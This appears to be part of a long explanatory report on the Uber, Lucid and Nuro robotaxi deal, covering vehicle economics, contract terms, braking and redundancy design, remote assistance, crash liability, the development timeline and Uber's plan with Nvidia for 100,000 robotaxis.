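The Midsize saves about 10 cents a mile compared with the Gravity. Robotaxis also drive without passengers to reach the next rider or a charger. If a third of all miles are empty, the saving is about 15 cents per paid mile. The Gravity would have to last about 479,000 miles to match the Midsize's cost per mile.

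The prices Uber will actually pay remain secret, and these figures exclude Nuro's hardware, charging, cleaning, insurance, repairs and borrowing. If the self-driving hardware cost an assumed $30,000 in either car, the Midsize would still be 10 cents a mile cheaper, but the percentage saving would fall from 37% to 27%. More expensive shared equipment would reduce that percentage further.

The 300,000-mile lifetime is uncertain too. Lucid's standard warranty, attached to the first production agreement, covers the battery for eight years or 100,000 miles and excludes taxis and paid ride services, but a redacted addendum changes the warranty for Uber's vehicles. If both models lasted only 150,000 miles, the saving from the Midsize would double to 20 cents a mile.

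The Gravity still has a role. The companies launched the programme as a premium service, and the larger car makes sense if enough riders will pay an extra dollar or so for a ten-mile trip. Lucid also already makes the Gravity, while the Midsize Plus is not due until late 2028.

Because the Midsize is cheaper, Lucid's revenue from the deal would also grow more slowly than the number of cars. At the same illustrative prices, 20,000 Gravity vehicles would bring in about $1.6 billion, while 10,000 Gravity and 25,000 Midsize vehicles would bring in about $2.05 billion, only 28% more.

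### Does the deal guarantee Lucid's sales?

Lucid can reasonably treat Uber's commitment as firmer than demand from private buyers, who have no obligation to buy. Uber has signed a contract that specifies a number of vehicles and has few published exit terms. Whether the contract guarantees sales depends on what happens if the programme goes wrong.

Lucid promised to make "all commercially reasonable efforts" to meet its production and delivery dates, which is weaker than promising to meet them. It must tell Uber promptly about any delay. A late start of production does not by itself use up the six-year buying period, because that period has not yet begun. Late deliveries after production starts are more dangerous for Lucid, because filling orders on time is one of the conditions of Uber's duty to buy. Lucid redacted the clause on the consequences it faces for a delay, so it is unclear whether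 a few months of late deliveries would bring a penalty, a smaller minimum purchase or nothing.

Uber might have to buy vehicles that it could not yet use as robotaxis if Lucid delivered good cars on time but Nuro's system was not ready. The published conditions concern Lucid's work, and the contract makes Nuro, not Lucid, responsible for showing that the driving system meets the rules. Uber or Nuro must also obtain the permits for driving without a human.

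The buying period would keep running in the meantime, because it starts when Lucid begins production, not when passengers can book a ride. If service began a year after production, Uber would have five years instead of six to put 20,000 cars into service, or 4,000 a year instead of 3,333. The redacted grounds for reducing the minimum may protect Uber in that case. Another heavily redacted clause appears to cover adding a participant to the programme, possibly as a substitute for Nuro. It keeps Uber's duty to buy in force unless the two companies agree to change it.

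The contract has a category for faults that appear only when the car and the driving system work together, such as a car that brakes normally for a human but too late when Nuro's computer sends the command. Lucid must help find the cause, and whoever is at fault is responsible, but blame would be hard to assign. Uber and Lucid could spend months arguing over whether such a fault means Lucid has failed to meet its conditions.

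Uber might also want fewer cars even if everything works, because riders prefer Waymo or another supplier offers a better vehicle. Its March 2026 agreement with the carmaker Rivian provides for a similar vehicle production contract. The published reasons for reducing the minimum do not include a change of mind, so under the published terms Uber would be in breach if it stopped at, for example, 12,000 Gravity vehicles and bought no Midsize vehicles.

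But the visible terms do not include a take-or-pay clause, which would make Uber pay for the vehicles even if it did not take them. If Uber bought too few, Lucid would have to claim damages, and a seller normally claims its lost profit, not the full price of goods it never delivered. That profit could be small, since Lucid spent about $532 million making and delivering what it sold in the second quarter of 2025, for revenue of $259 million. Some of that spending went to factory costs that extra sales would help cover, so an additional robotaxi might still be profitable. Proving this would be difficult, however, and contracts like this one often rule out claims for lost profit. Lucid redacted the passage that would show whether this contract does.

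Lucid might also struggle to find another buyer for the robotaxi. Both production agreements have an article with "exclusivity" in its title that restricts what Lucid can do for a period after production starts, but Lucid redacted the details of the restriction. If Lucid agreed not to sell similar robotaxis to Uber's competitors, Uber could buy slowly for years while Lucid had nobody else to sell them to.

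## Who builds, drives, owns and runs the robotaxi

Lucid would find the robotaxi hard to sell to anyone outside the deal, partly because it supplies only the car. Nuro's software drives the car, Uber or a fleet partner owns and runs it, and Uber brings the passengers. The companies therefore need contracts to settle questions that a single company could decide internally, such as who may update the software and who pays after a crash.

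### From the factory to the ride

Lucid plans to build the robotaxi at its factory in Casa Grande, Arizona. The first production agreement, which Lucid filed in July 2025, also lets it use its plant in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, or any other site it chooses. Nuro specifies the self-driving hardware and introduces Lucid to suppliers. Lucid then buys the parts and installs them on its assembly line.

Before a car leaves the factory, Lucid inspects it and certifies that it meets motor vehicle safety standards. At that point, only a person can drive it. It receives Nuro's self-driving software when Uber commissions it for service, according to the July 2025 announcement by Lucid and its partners.

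Nuro can then update the cars' software over the air. Lucid must give Nuro the access it needs, but does not test or install the updates and accepts no liability for defects in them. This is sensible because Lucid did not write the software, but it means that a car Lucid built and certified can start driving differently without Lucid having tested the new version.

Nuro is also responsible for the safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the vehicle is safe enough for its intended use. Lucid must supply its information about the car. Uber and Lucid expect the safety case to cover the car and the driving system working together, including where the car will operate, how it interacts with people, and whether it meets performance requirements agreed on by all three companies.

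Riders will book the car in the Uber app once it is in service. Employees will take the first driverless rides, before the public launch, according to GeekRadar's *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (2026).

### The car shown at CES

In January 2026, the companies showed a production-intent car in Las Vegas, meaning the design was intended for production but factory production had not started. It looked much like an ordinary Gravity, apart from the equipment on its roof.

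#### Lucid's car

Lucid's main selling point for the Gravity is its range, which is 450 miles under the US Environmental Protection Agency's test procedure. A robotaxi that spends 12 hours a day on the road at an average of 20 mph covers 240 miles, so it could work a full day and charge overnight. The 450-mile figure is for the ordinary Gravity, and the robotaxi will probably not go as far because its roof equipment adds drag and its computer uses electricity.

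The Gravity's duplicate systems matter more for safety. A human driver can press harder on the pedal if the brakes lose power assistance, but a robotaxi has nobody to do that. Self-driving cars therefore typically need two sets of steering, braking, power and communication systems, and carmakers often have to add the second set at great expense, EVMagz reported. The Gravity already had duplicate steering, brakes and control units, and extra communication paths, according to Briefly's *Why Uber Picked The Lucid Gravity As Its Next-Gen Robotaxi*.

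Taoufiq Boussaid, Lucid's finance chief, said the Gravity needed "minimal changes" to become a robotaxi. That is hard to reconcile with Lucid listing engineering costs as a use for Uber's $300 million. His claim is more convincing for the steering and brakes than for the whole car, since Lucid still had to find room for the sensors, wiring and computer. He also acknowledged that the Gravity was not an obvious choice for a robotaxi because of its cost, InsideEVs reported.

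#### Nuro's sensors and Nvidia's computer

The Nuro Driver uses three kinds of sensor. Cameras can read signs and the colour of traffic lights. Lidar measures distance with laser light to build a three-dimensional picture, even at night. Radar uses radio waves, which work better than light in fog, and directly measures how fast an object is approaching. A camera might struggle to detect a pedestrian in dark clothes at night, for example, but lidar can still register a solid object in the road.

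Some of these sensors are in the car's body, and the rest are in a low unit on the roof that the companies call the halo. Lucid's design chief, Derek Jenkins, calls it the "tiara", according to GearCrushers. The sensors on the roof have a better view over parked cars. The halo also has lights that display the rider's initials, which helps riders find their car when several identical robotaxis are waiting.

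The sensors feed a computer based on DRIVE AGX Thor, which the chipmaker Nvidia designed for vehicles. Nuro's software runs on this computer and makes the driving decisions, continuously identifying the objects around the car, predicting where they will move and planning a path. According to Lucid (2026) and its partners, the software combines an end-to-end AI model, which learns to turn sensor data into driving, with separate safety logic that engineers can check.

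Nvidia also supplies Thor for the driving system of Aurora, which took over Uber's old self-driving unit, so Thor alone does not set this robotaxi apart from its competitors. Nvidia's wider agreement with Uber is separate from its role in this car.

#### Uber's cabin

Uber designed what passengers see and use. Screens let them change the temperature, seat heating and music, contact support, or ask the car to pull over. Another display shows what the car has detected and what it plans to do, such as giving way to a pedestrian. Without this display, a passenger who sees no reason for a stop may assume the car has broken down.

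The cabin holds up to six passengers and their luggage. It still has a steering wheel and a driver's seat, so staff can drive the car manually. The robotaxi keeps Lucid's badges, but the contract bars Lucid from marketing to Uber's riders in connection with the programme without Uber's consent.

### Where the car ends and the driving system begins

Nuro decides what the car should do, and Lucid's systems carry out those decisions. Lucid's *Robotaxi Readiness* (2026) describes how this works for braking, the clearest example.

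Suppose the robotaxi is travelling at 30 mph, or 13.4 metres per second, when a pedestrian steps into the road, and Nuro's software decides to stop within 30 metres. The required deceleration is the speed squared divided by twice the distance:

13.4² ÷ (2 × 30) ≈ 3 metres per second squared

The software sends that figure to the car, where Lucid's system divides the braking between regenerative and hydraulic brakes. In regenerative braking, the motors run as generators, slowing the car and returning energy to the battery. Hydraulic brakes use fluid pressure to squeeze pads against discs on the wheels, which turns the energy into heat.

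The right split between motor and disc braking depends on the state of the car. For illustration, the motors might do 80% of the braking when the battery is half full, but only 30% when it is nearly full and can absorb less energy. The discs would do the rest. Nuro's request would be the same in both cases.

Without this arrangement, Nuro's software would have to calculate the brake pressure itself, allowing for the battery, the slope of the road and the weight of up to six passengers. Nuro would have to redo that work for every model of car. A request for deceleration is much easier to reuse, which matters because Nuro wants to license its system to many carmakers.

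Lucid's and Nuro's work overlaps somewhat, because the software needs data on what the car can do. Lucid says its brakes have duplicate pressure and position sensors that show Nuro's system how much braking force is available. If less is available than usual, the software has to slow the car earlier and leave a longer gap.

The car's response time also matters. At 30 mph, a delay of a tenth of a second between the software's request to brake and the braking itself adds 1.3 metres to the stopping distance. If Lucid switched to a brake part that responded more slowly, Nuro's software could miscalculate the stopping distance even though both products worked as designed. The contract therefore requires Uber's written consent for changes to the car, with exceptions for legal requirements, hazards and changes that do not affect Nuro's specifications. Lucid must also work with Nuro to prevent changes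 from causing faults.

It is less clear which company's system controls the braking in an emergency. Lucid does not explain in its article whether the Gravity's own emergency braking stays on while Nuro's system drives. Keeping it on could catch a mistake by Nuro's software, but could also cause a hard stop that the software had not predicted. In the Volvo that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, Uber had switched off the carmaker's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving.

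### What happens when a component fails

Lucid calls its braking "fail-operational", meaning that the brakes keep working after a component fails. For example, if one pressure sensor stopped working, the system could use the other. Lucid also duplicates the sensors for the steering angle and the turning force on the steering.

A car running on its backup after a failure can't safely keep driving all day, because another failure might leave it with no working system. Lucid's backup has to keep the car controllable, while Nuro's software has to decide whether to finish the trip or pull over, and where to stop.

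If a camera or lidar unit fails, the other sensors may still cover part of the same area, though perhaps not well enough for the car to keep driving. A failure of the main computer is more serious because it runs the driving software. The companies did not mention a backup for it in their CES announcement. The car would need an independent way to stop safely, which the safety case should explain.

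Lucid says it tests these systems in simulations connected to real hardware, on closed courses and in extreme temperatures. Its article is good evidence of how it divided the work with Nuro. But the article is promotional, and Lucid published no stopping distances or failure rates with it, so it is weak evidence of how well the robotaxi performs.

### What is exclusive to Uber

The companies describe the programme as exclusive to Uber, but the published exclusivity covers only how riders book these particular robotaxis. Riders can book them only through Uber, whoever owns them, so a fleet partner that bought 500 could not also offer them on Uber's competitor Lyft.

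| Company | What it has reserved for Uber | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Lucid | The robotaxis in this programme, plus a redacted restriction for a limited time after production starts | Sell ordinary Gravitys to anyone |
| Nuro | Its work on these robotaxis | License the Nuro Driver for other robotaxis, commercial fleets and private cars |
| Nvidia | Nothing known | Sell Thor to other companies |

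Lucid evidently hopes to win other self-driving companies as customers despite the redacted restriction. On its August 2025 earnings call, it promoted the Gravity as an ideal platform for other companies' self-driving systems, according to MarketBeat's *Lucid Group Q2 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*. GearCrushers reported that Lucid will put the robotaxi's technology into cars for private buyers.

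Nuro did not sign the contract between Uber and Lucid, so that contract cannot directly restrict whom Nuro works with. Uber's own agreement with Nuro is not public and may include such limits. But Nuro's whole business plan is to license its technology to many customers, so a broad restriction would undermine a company Uber has invested in.

Uber has kept its own options open. Through its other self-driving partnerships, it can offer rival robotaxis beside Lucid's in the same city.

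### Owning and maintaining the fleet

Uber and Lucid did not name any fleet partners in the July 2025 contract. A fleet partner's payment terms would be in its own agreement with Uber.

The owner of a robotaxi loses money when the car sits idle or wears out early. If Uber uses fleet partners, it can offer thousands of robotaxis without paying for them all. But the partners will want a return on their money, and they may ask Uber to guarantee them a certain number of trips, which would leave Uber with much of the risk.

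Several companies share the maintenance:

- Uber or its fleet partner keeps the cars charged, clean and ready for service.
- Lucid handles warranty work and other support under a separate agreement, and sells spare parts for repairs outside the warranty.
- Nuro updates the driving software and must promptly fix faults that it causes.

These jobs can overlap when, for example, a lidar unit gets dirty. The fleet operator presumably cleans it. If the dirt keeps coming back because of where the unit sits on the roof, Lucid may have to alter the car, and if the software should have recognized the problem sooner, Nuro has to fix the software.

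Between Uber and Lucid, only Lucid can decide to recall the cars, and it must arrange the repairs at its own expense. Uber has to cooperate and pass on any sign of a safety defect. Uber can presumably still take cars off its app while Lucid decides, which would protect riders sooner.

### Remote assistance

A driverless car sometimes meets a situation its software cannot resolve, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light. In remote assistance, a person elsewhere looks at information from the car and advises it. This differs from remote driving, in which the person steers and brakes.

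Nuro described its remote assistance in a letter of 3 March 2026, which Senator Edward J. Markey's office published. Nuro's remote assistants work in the United States, hold US driving licences and give the system "limited, structured input". The Nuro Driver, not the assistants, stays in control of the car, and Nuro designed it to reject advice that would create a safety risk. If the car loses its connection completely, it brings itself to a safe state.

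A letter from Motional, another self-driving company, gives a fuller example of such advice. If traffic blocks a pick-up area, Motional's car stops and proposes a plan. The assistant can approve it or suggest another, such as changing lanes twice to get around the obstruction. The car then checks its surroundings again and moves only if the way is clear.

Nuro told Markey's staff that information takes about 200 milliseconds to travel one way. If the reply takes as long, the exchange lasts 400 milliseconds, plus the time the person needs to think. A car moving at 25 mph covers about 4.5 metres in 400 milliseconds. The delay would be a serious problem for remote driving, but it matters much less if the car has already stopped to ask for help.

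The greater uncertainty is how often the cars need help. All seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned, including Nuro and Waymo, refused to disclose this, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The frequency affects the cost as well as the safety of a robotaxi service. A fleet of 5,000 cars needs 100 assistants at a time if each can look after 50 cars, but 1,000 if each can manage only five.

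The promise that a car will reject bad advice also deserves some caution. Waymo had given the same assurance that its cars could reject such suggestions, but the NTSB found that one passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The incident is not direct evidence about Nuro's software.

Uber already runs customer support for its other rides, and it would help passengers who contact support through the cabin screen or leave a phone in the car. Nuro would help when a car is stuck, for example behind a fallen tree. Both teams would have to work together in an accident.

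### Who pays after a crash

If a robotaxi hits a cyclist, the cyclist could sue any or all of the companies, because contracts between them do not limit an outsider's right to sue. The contracts determine which company pays in the end.

If a fault in the car, such as defective brakes, leads to a claim against Uber, Lucid would generally have to defend Uber and cover its losses. If the driving software is at fault, Nuro must compensate Lucid for claims against Lucid. Uber has to protect Lucid from certain other claims. Lucid redacted most of the details, including many of the exceptions, so this is only an outline.

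Claims are harder to handle when the cause is unclear or more than one company contributed. Uber and Lucid call these joint claims and have rules for which of them leads the defence, but Lucid redacted those rules. When a fault lies between the car and Nuro's system, the companies share responsibility for correcting it in proportion to blame. Dividing the blame requires records from both products, and the companies' terms for sharing data are also secret.

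Each company must carry insurance. Lucid's covers product defects, and Uber or its fleet partner insures the operation of the cars. Nuro has its own cover under its agreement with Lucid. The amounts are not public, but they matter because Lucid's finances are weak, and if it ran out of money it might not be able to pay what it has promised.

### Three companies or one

Waymo is the natural comparison. It also uses cars from outside manufacturers, so it too has to integrate its driving system with another company's vehicle, and it offers some of its rides through Uber. The main difference is that Waymo both develops the driving system and runs the service.

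The best argument for Waymo's approach is that Waymo can learn and respond faster. If its cars keep stopping at a particular junction, Waymo can examine the records, change the software and keep its cars away from the junction in the meantime. Uber, Nuro and perhaps a fleet partner would have to coordinate to do this, along with Lucid if the car itself needed changing. Only Uber and Lucid have members on the contract's monthly steering committee, so Nuro has to work through other channels. Waymo also does not have to share the profit from a ride in its own app with a separate software company.

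The best argument for dividing the work among three companies is that each has to do less. Nuro doesn't have to finance tens of thousands of cars or persuade millions of people to install a new app, and it can spread the cost of its software over other customers. Uber can send a human driver when no robotaxi is free, and can turn to another supplier if Nuro falls behind. Uber's history supports this argument, because the company spent billions trying to control both the driving system and the service, and failed at the driving system.

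Waymo's lead is strong evidence that one company can make the combination work. Waymo already runs thousands of cars, while the Uber service has yet to open to the public. But Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009, seven years before Nuro was founded, so the lead also reflects a long head start and a very rich parent company.

For a new service, Waymo's approach is probably better, because finding and fixing problems quickly matters more than adding cars cheaply. The three-company approach becomes more attractive with thousands of cars in many cities, when money, local operations and a steady supply of riders matter more. Uber and its partners designed their arrangement for that larger fleet, but they first have to get through the early stage with a small one.

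## The half year from announcement to CES 2026

When Uber, Lucid and Nuro announced their deal on 17 July 2025, a prototype Gravity was already driving itself around Nuro's closed course in Las Vegas, according to the companies. They unveiled a production-intent robotaxi at CES in the same city on 5 January 2026. The table also covers the steps before and just after that half year.

| Date | Company | Step |
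|---|---|---|
| 16 February 2024 | Uber and Lucid | Sign a confidentiality agreement |
| About July 2024 | All three | Begin working towards a deal, by Nuro's account |
| About March 2025 | All three | Tell their staff about the project, according to an unconfirmed report |
| 17 July 2025 | All three | Announce the deal, with a prototype already running on Nuro's course |
| September 2025 | Lucid | Delivers the first cars for the test fleet to Nuro |
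| By 29 October 2025 | Probably Nuro | Has people driving test cars manually on public roads |
| Early November 2025 | Nuro | Is finishing its integration work on the first batch |
| December 2025 | Nuro | Begins road tests in which its system drives and a safety operator supervises |
| 5 January 2026 | All three | Unveil the production-intent car |
| February 2026 | Lucid | Delivers the last of the test cars |

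### Before the announcement

Nuro co-founder Dave Ferguson said the agreement had been a year in the making, as Korosec (2025) reported in *Uber makes multi-million-dollar investment in Lucid and Nuro*. That puts the first talks around July 2024, about two months before Nuro announced it would license its system. Uber spent some of that time looking at almost every other self-driving company, Ferguson said, so the three partners did not spend the whole year on joint engineering.

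Uber and Lucid had been in contact at least 17 months before the deal. The vehicle contract that Lucid filed refers to a confidentiality agreement between them dated 16 February 2024. Companies sign such agreements before sharing any kind of sensitive information, so the date does not show that they were already discussing a robotaxi.

*Here's What Wasn't Mentioned in the Uber-Nuro-Lucid Deal*, a July 2025 article in the transport newsletter Ride AI, gives the best clue to when engineering began. It reported that the partners had announced the project internally four months earlier, and that getting the prototype's hardware to work had taken about that long. It also reported that the car in the announcement video was still mostly 3D-printed. 3D printing suits a first prototype because it needs no moulds, but it is far too slow for making thousands of cars.

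The newsletter named no source for these details, so some caution is warranted. They are plausible, though, because a car that could drive itself in mid-July must have taken some time to build, and Ferguson said that Lucid's and Nuro's engineers had already made progress.

Under the contract, those engineers started with the Gravity that Lucid was already building and had certified for sale in North America. Its body, battery, suspension and airbags already met safety rules.

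Ferguson said the Gravity also had the duplicate hardware required for Level 3 automation, in which the driver can look away but must take over when alerted. This hardware has to keep the car under control until the driver responds, and a Level 4 car can use much of it. Ferguson called the integration "almost a delight". He was promoting the partnership, but the existing duplicate systems would have saved work.

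Lucid had software problems with the Gravity as it increased production, and in December 2025 Winterhoff emailed owners to apologize, according to TechCrunch's *This is Uber’s new robotaxi from Lucid and Nuro* (2026). Nuro began testing its system in the Gravity on public roads the same month.

Nuro brought more than nine years of software development to the deal. Its vehicles had driven over a million miles autonomously by September 2024, according to The Verge. Besides its delivery pods, they included Toyota Priuses fitted with self-driving hardware, so Nuro had already used its system in ordinary passenger cars.

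Not all of that experience carried over to the Gravity, which is much larger than a delivery pod and responds differently to steering and braking. Some of the hardware was also new. Nuro had presented its next-generation sensor design on its blog on 18 June, only a month before Zhu and Ferguson (2025) announced the deal there in *All Roads, All Rides, All Over the World*. Nuro therefore had to check its software with a new car and new sensors.

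### From one prototype to a test fleet

Lucid (2025) described the Gravity cars it delivered to Nuro in September 2025 as the first in the "engineering fleet", which Nuro would use for testing. Electrek's *Lucid, Uber, and Nuro unveil production-intent Gravity robotaxi with road testing underway* (2026) says Nuro received its first Gravity that month, but that can't be quite right, because Nuro was already running a Gravity prototype in July.

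Nuro then began integrating its system into the cars. By 29 October, people were driving them manually on public roads, a Nuro spokesperson said in Insurance Journal's *Uber Taking on Waymo in San Francisco With Lucid, Nuro Robotaxis* (2025). The companies did not explain why, but developers commonly use manual driving to record sensor data and check the sensors' alignment before letting the software control the car.

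Winterhoff told investors on 5 November that Nuro was "now finalizing their integration" of the first batch and would then begin further tests, according to MarketBeat's *Lucid Group Q3 2025 Earnings Report* (2025). In December, Nuro ran its self-driving system on public roads in the San Francisco Bay Area under the supervision of safety operators.

Nuro's system began driving the cars in on-road tests in December, by which time people had been driving them on public roads for at least a month. Sriram and Roy (2026), in *Lucid, Nuro, Uber debut robotaxi ahead of launch this year*, wrote only that on-road testing began in December, which can seem to conflict with the reports of October. The companies' announcement, in Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Lucid, Nuro, and Uber Unveil Robotaxi at CES* (2026), refers to "autonomous on-road testing".

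Nuro went from its first fleet cars to supervised autonomous driving on public roads in about three months. That was quick, but Nuro had the July prototype to learn from and did not need the whole fleet to begin.

Korosec reported in *Uber to launch a premium robotaxi service in Waymo's turf* (2025) that in October the companies expected the fleet to grow to about 100 cars, while Uber gave a target of more than 100. Lucid (2026) announced in April that it had finished delivering all the test vehicles in February. Yet Nuro described its fleet that same month as "nearing 100", according to Electrek (2026). The companies may have settled for slightly fewer cars than planned, or Nuro may still have been fitting out some of the delivered cars.

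Lucid's factory was probably not the main reason the deliveries took five months. It built 3,891 vehicles in the third quarter of 2025, or about 42 a day, so 100 cars were less than three days of output. Shortages of magnets, aluminium and chips disrupted the Gravity's production that year and may have caused some delay. Spreading out the deliveries also made sense because if Nuro found, for example, that a bracket blocked a camera's view, Lucid could correct the problem in the cars it had yet to build.

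### Which work could overlap

While Nuro tested the first cars, Lucid could prepare to build thousands more. In July, Lucid said it would use part of Uber's $300 million to upgrade its assembly line to install Nuro's hardware, Transport Topics reported. Nuro did not need the upgraded line for its tests, and it could improve its software in simulation even when no car was available. Uber could design the passenger screens before the car was ready to carry anyone.

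Lucid and Uber planned for this overlap in their contract. They agreed on a first set of Nuro's hardware specifications by 16 July and expected to revise it as they tested prototypes. Each revision required a formal change request.

Overlapping the work saves time but makes late changes expensive. Suppose a test shows that a roof camera needs to move five centimetres. An engineer might print a new bracket for a prototype in a day. But if Lucid has already bought the moulds and wiring for the production car, it may have to replace them and test the roof for leaks again.

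Some work still had to wait for another company:

- Nuro could not fit out the test fleet until Lucid delivered the cars.
- Uber's cabin display could not show what the car had detected until it received that information from Nuro's software.
- Lucid could not be sure of the final hardware design until Nuro had tested it.
- Lucid could not start production until the companies had completed the final validation, the checks that the finished design does what it should.

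The display car's screens at CES showed a robotaxi moving through city streets, but the companies did not yet have an interactive version of Uber's software for visitors to try, TechCrunch reported.

Uber completed its share purchase on 4 September, seven weeks after the companies announced that the first prototype was running, so Lucid and Nuro had built it before that money arrived. Uber may have paid for prototypes separately, but Lucid redacted the terms.

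The companies have disclosed little about how they organized the work from week to week. Lucid redacted the planned number of prototypes and the production schedule, and the milestones for Uber's investment in Nuro are also secret. The companies have not published how many engineers they assigned or which tasks ran late.

On 5 November, Lucid put vehicle engineering, digital systems and software under one senior vice president to speed up decisions. It did not connect the reorganization to the robotaxi.

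### What "production-intent" means

"Production-intent" is a manufacturer's own description of a design it plans to build in its factory, and it can still change that design.

| Type of vehicle | Purpose | Example in this programme |
|---|---|---|
| Concept car | To show an idea or a style that the company may never build | None shown publicly |
| Engineering prototype | To develop and test the design, sometimes with temporary parts | The July 2025 prototype and the cars on Bay Area roads in December |
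| Production-intent vehicle | To show or test the design planned for the factory | The car at CES |
| Production vehicle | To go to a customer after the start of production | None by January 2026 |

The CES car was a version of a model already on sale rather than just a concept. Uber had signed a contract to buy it in large numbers, and Lucid had chosen the factory that would build it. TechCrunch described the CES car as a more polished version of the test car the companies had been showing in press photographs since the summer.

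It was not a production vehicle either. Lucid expected to start production later in 2026, "pending final validation", and gave no firm date. If a test before then had shown water leaking into the roof unit, Lucid could have redesigned the seal without also having to alter its factory tools and repair cars it had already built.

An engineering prototype can also be production-intent, since the first term describes the vehicle's purpose and the second its design. Lucid's contract with Uber defines an "Alpha Vehicle" as a pre-production prototype and a "Beta Vehicle" as a later test car, built to the intended specifications with the self-driving hardware on board and used to test nearly all the features of the production model. The CES car seems closest to a Beta Vehicle, but the companies used neither name for it in their announcement. They called the cars then on the road "engineering prototypes".

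Electrek published Uber's footage of the new car driving around Las Vegas but did not report whether Nuro's system or a person was driving it.

The test cars and production cars also differ in how the hardware is fitted. Electrek described the September cars as retrofits, meaning that engineers added the equipment to finished cars. On production cars, Lucid will install the hardware on the assembly line. TechCrunch contrasted this with Waymo, which has to take apart the Jaguar SUVs it receives and rebuild them with its own equipment. In November, Lucid was still saying that it would install the hardware on the line as the launch approached.

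If a camera is mounted pointing one degree to the side of where the software assumes, an object 50 metres away appears about 0.9 metres from its true position. That could make a cyclist at the edge of the road seem to be in the car's lane. Engineers can measure and correct the error on each test car, but a factory has to do so reliably on thousands. Successful tests of the retrofitted cars would therefore not prove that Lucid's assembly line could produce equally good ones.

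An Uber spokesperson said in October that the vehicles for public rides would not come from the test fleet, Insurance Journal reported. The test cars apparently do not count towards Uber's 20,000 vehicles, because the contract counts purchases made after production starts.

### Was the robotaxi developed in half a year?

At CES, TechCrunch described the robotaxi as having been "in the works for more than half a year". This is true, but it is easy to misread as the total development time. The answer depends on where the count begins:

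| Starting point | Time until the CES unveiling |
|---|---|
| Uber and Lucid's confidentiality agreement, February 2024 | Almost 23 months |
| First talks, by Ferguson's account, about July 2024 | About 18 months |
| Internal announcement, by Ride AI's account, about March 2025 | About 10 months |
| Public announcement, 17 July 2025 | 172 days |

The 10-month figure is probably the best estimate of how long the joint engineering took, though it relies on the newsletter's unnamed source. The longer periods include negotiations, and the confidentiality agreement may have had nothing to do with the robotaxi. The 172-day count starts at the public announcement, after the first prototype was built. That prototype was arguably the hardest part of the early work because it showed that Nuro's system could control the Gravity.

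These periods exclude the years Lucid spent designing the Gravity and Nuro spent writing its software. A company that started without a car or a driving system could not have followed the same schedule.

In July 2025 the partners had a prototype on a closed course. By January 2026 they had a growing test fleet, supervised autonomous driving on public roads and a near-final design. Other companies could reasonably take this progress as evidence that Nuro can move its system into a new car quickly, which matters for its licensing plan. The evidence is weaker for cars that lack the Gravity's duplicate hardware.

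Development was also unfinished at CES. Lucid had yet to deliver the last test cars, and the companies still had to validate the design and start production. They also had to show that the car was safe without a person ready to take over, which may take far longer than fitting sensors. In Axios' *Cash cab* (2025), John Krafcik, a former chief executive of Waymo, said of the whole industry that publicizing partnerships before the technology is safe and ready "puts the cart way ahead of the ...". Krafcik used to run a competitor, but his warning fits the CES unveiling, where the partners showed a nearly finished car after only about a month of autonomous road tests.

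In a post on 25 November 2025, Lucid told readers to expect milestones over "the next 12+ months" as it prepared for launch, at least twice the time between the announcement and CES.

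## The Uber–Nvidia plan for 100,000 robotaxis

On 28 October 2025, while Nuro was still working on the first Lucid test cars, Uber and Nvidia announced a plan for a larger fleet. Nvidia set a target of 100,000 self-driving vehicles for Uber's network, five times the Lucid order at the time. The target includes the Lucid order, but only the Lucid figure comes from a purchase contract.

### What the companies promised

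Nvidia said it could help Uber reach 100,000 vehicles "over time, starting in 2027", according to GamesBeat's *Robotaxis go mainstream*. The plan has no date for reaching that total. Bloomberg's *Uber Eyes 100,000 Nvidia-Based Robotaxis Starting in 2027* (2025) likewise described the figure as a goal Uber would reach "eventually".

At a press briefing, Nvidia vice president Kari Briski went further than Nvidia's press release. She told reporters that the companies would deploy more than 100,000 robotaxis, apparently within three years, or by about October 2028. The release is probably the better guide, since companies usually word releases more carefully than briefing remarks.

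Uber was more cautious in its own release, leaving out both the 100,000 figure and the year 2027 and writing only that it planned to "greatly expand its global autonomous fleets". It named only one carmaker, Stellantis, whose brands include Jeep and Peugeot. Stellantis would be among the first to supply Nvidia-powered cars and would deliver at least 5,000. It planned to start production in 2028 with help from the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, according to Transport Topics' *Uber to Deploy 100,000 Nvidia-Powered Robotaxis*.

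Uber said it would run the Stellantis cars itself, including charging, cleaning and remote assistance. It did not say who would own them. Stellantis would "deliver" the cars to Uber, which suggests a sale, but a fleet partner or leasing company could still pay for them.

Uber's fleet is still tiny compared with the target. In November 2026, Khosrowshahi expected about 700 fully autonomous vehicles on Uber by the end of the year and more than 2,000 by 2027, according to ABC Bourse's *Uber dépasse les attentes de Wall Street* (2026). Insider Monkey's *Uber Expects More Than 2,000 Driverless Vehicles in 2027* gives the second date as "in 2027", so that forecast is probably for some point during the year.

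If Uber had 2,000 vehicles at the end of 2027 and the number kept nearly tripling each year, it would have about 5,700 at the end of 2028, 16,300 at the end of 2029 and 46,600 at the end of 2030, and would pass 100,000 during 2031. To meet Briski's apparent deadline, it would have to add 98,000 vehicles in the first ten months of 2028, which is not realistic. Even 2031 is optimistic, because Khosrowshahi's figures cover all autonomous vehicles on Uber, including any that do not use Nvidia's technology.

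### What Nvidia supplies

Nvidia's main contribution is DRIVE Hyperion, a reference design for a self-driving car's computers and sensors. Carmakers build the cars and can adopt this design instead of developing their own. The current version, Hyperion 10, has two Thor computers, 14 cameras, nine radars, three lidars and 12 ultrasonic sensors, according to Nvidia's *Physical AI Takes the Wheel*. Nvidia duplicated the computing and sensing so that the car can keep driving if a component fails.

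A shared design makes it easier to move driving software from one car to another. Software trained on one arrangement of cameras will receive similar images of the road from a new car with the same arrangement. The developer still has to adapt the software to the new car's weight, steering and brakes, as Nuro did with the Gravity.

Nvidia also sells its own driving software, DRIVE AV, but carmakers can use Hyperion with another company's software. Nissan, for example, is developing a Hyperion car that runs on software from the British company Wayve. The Lucid robotaxi uses Nvidia's Thor computer, but Nuro's software drives it.

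Nvidia offers a family of open AI models called Alpamayo for developers writing their own software. According to Nvidia (2026), the latest version takes video from the car, its recent movements, directions and written prompts, and produces a path for the car and an account of its reasoning. In one difficult test, training a model on examples of such reasoning cut the average error in its predicted path by 43%, from 2.08 to 1.18. The test measured how closely the predicted path matched a reference route, so a better score does not necessarily mean fewer crashes.

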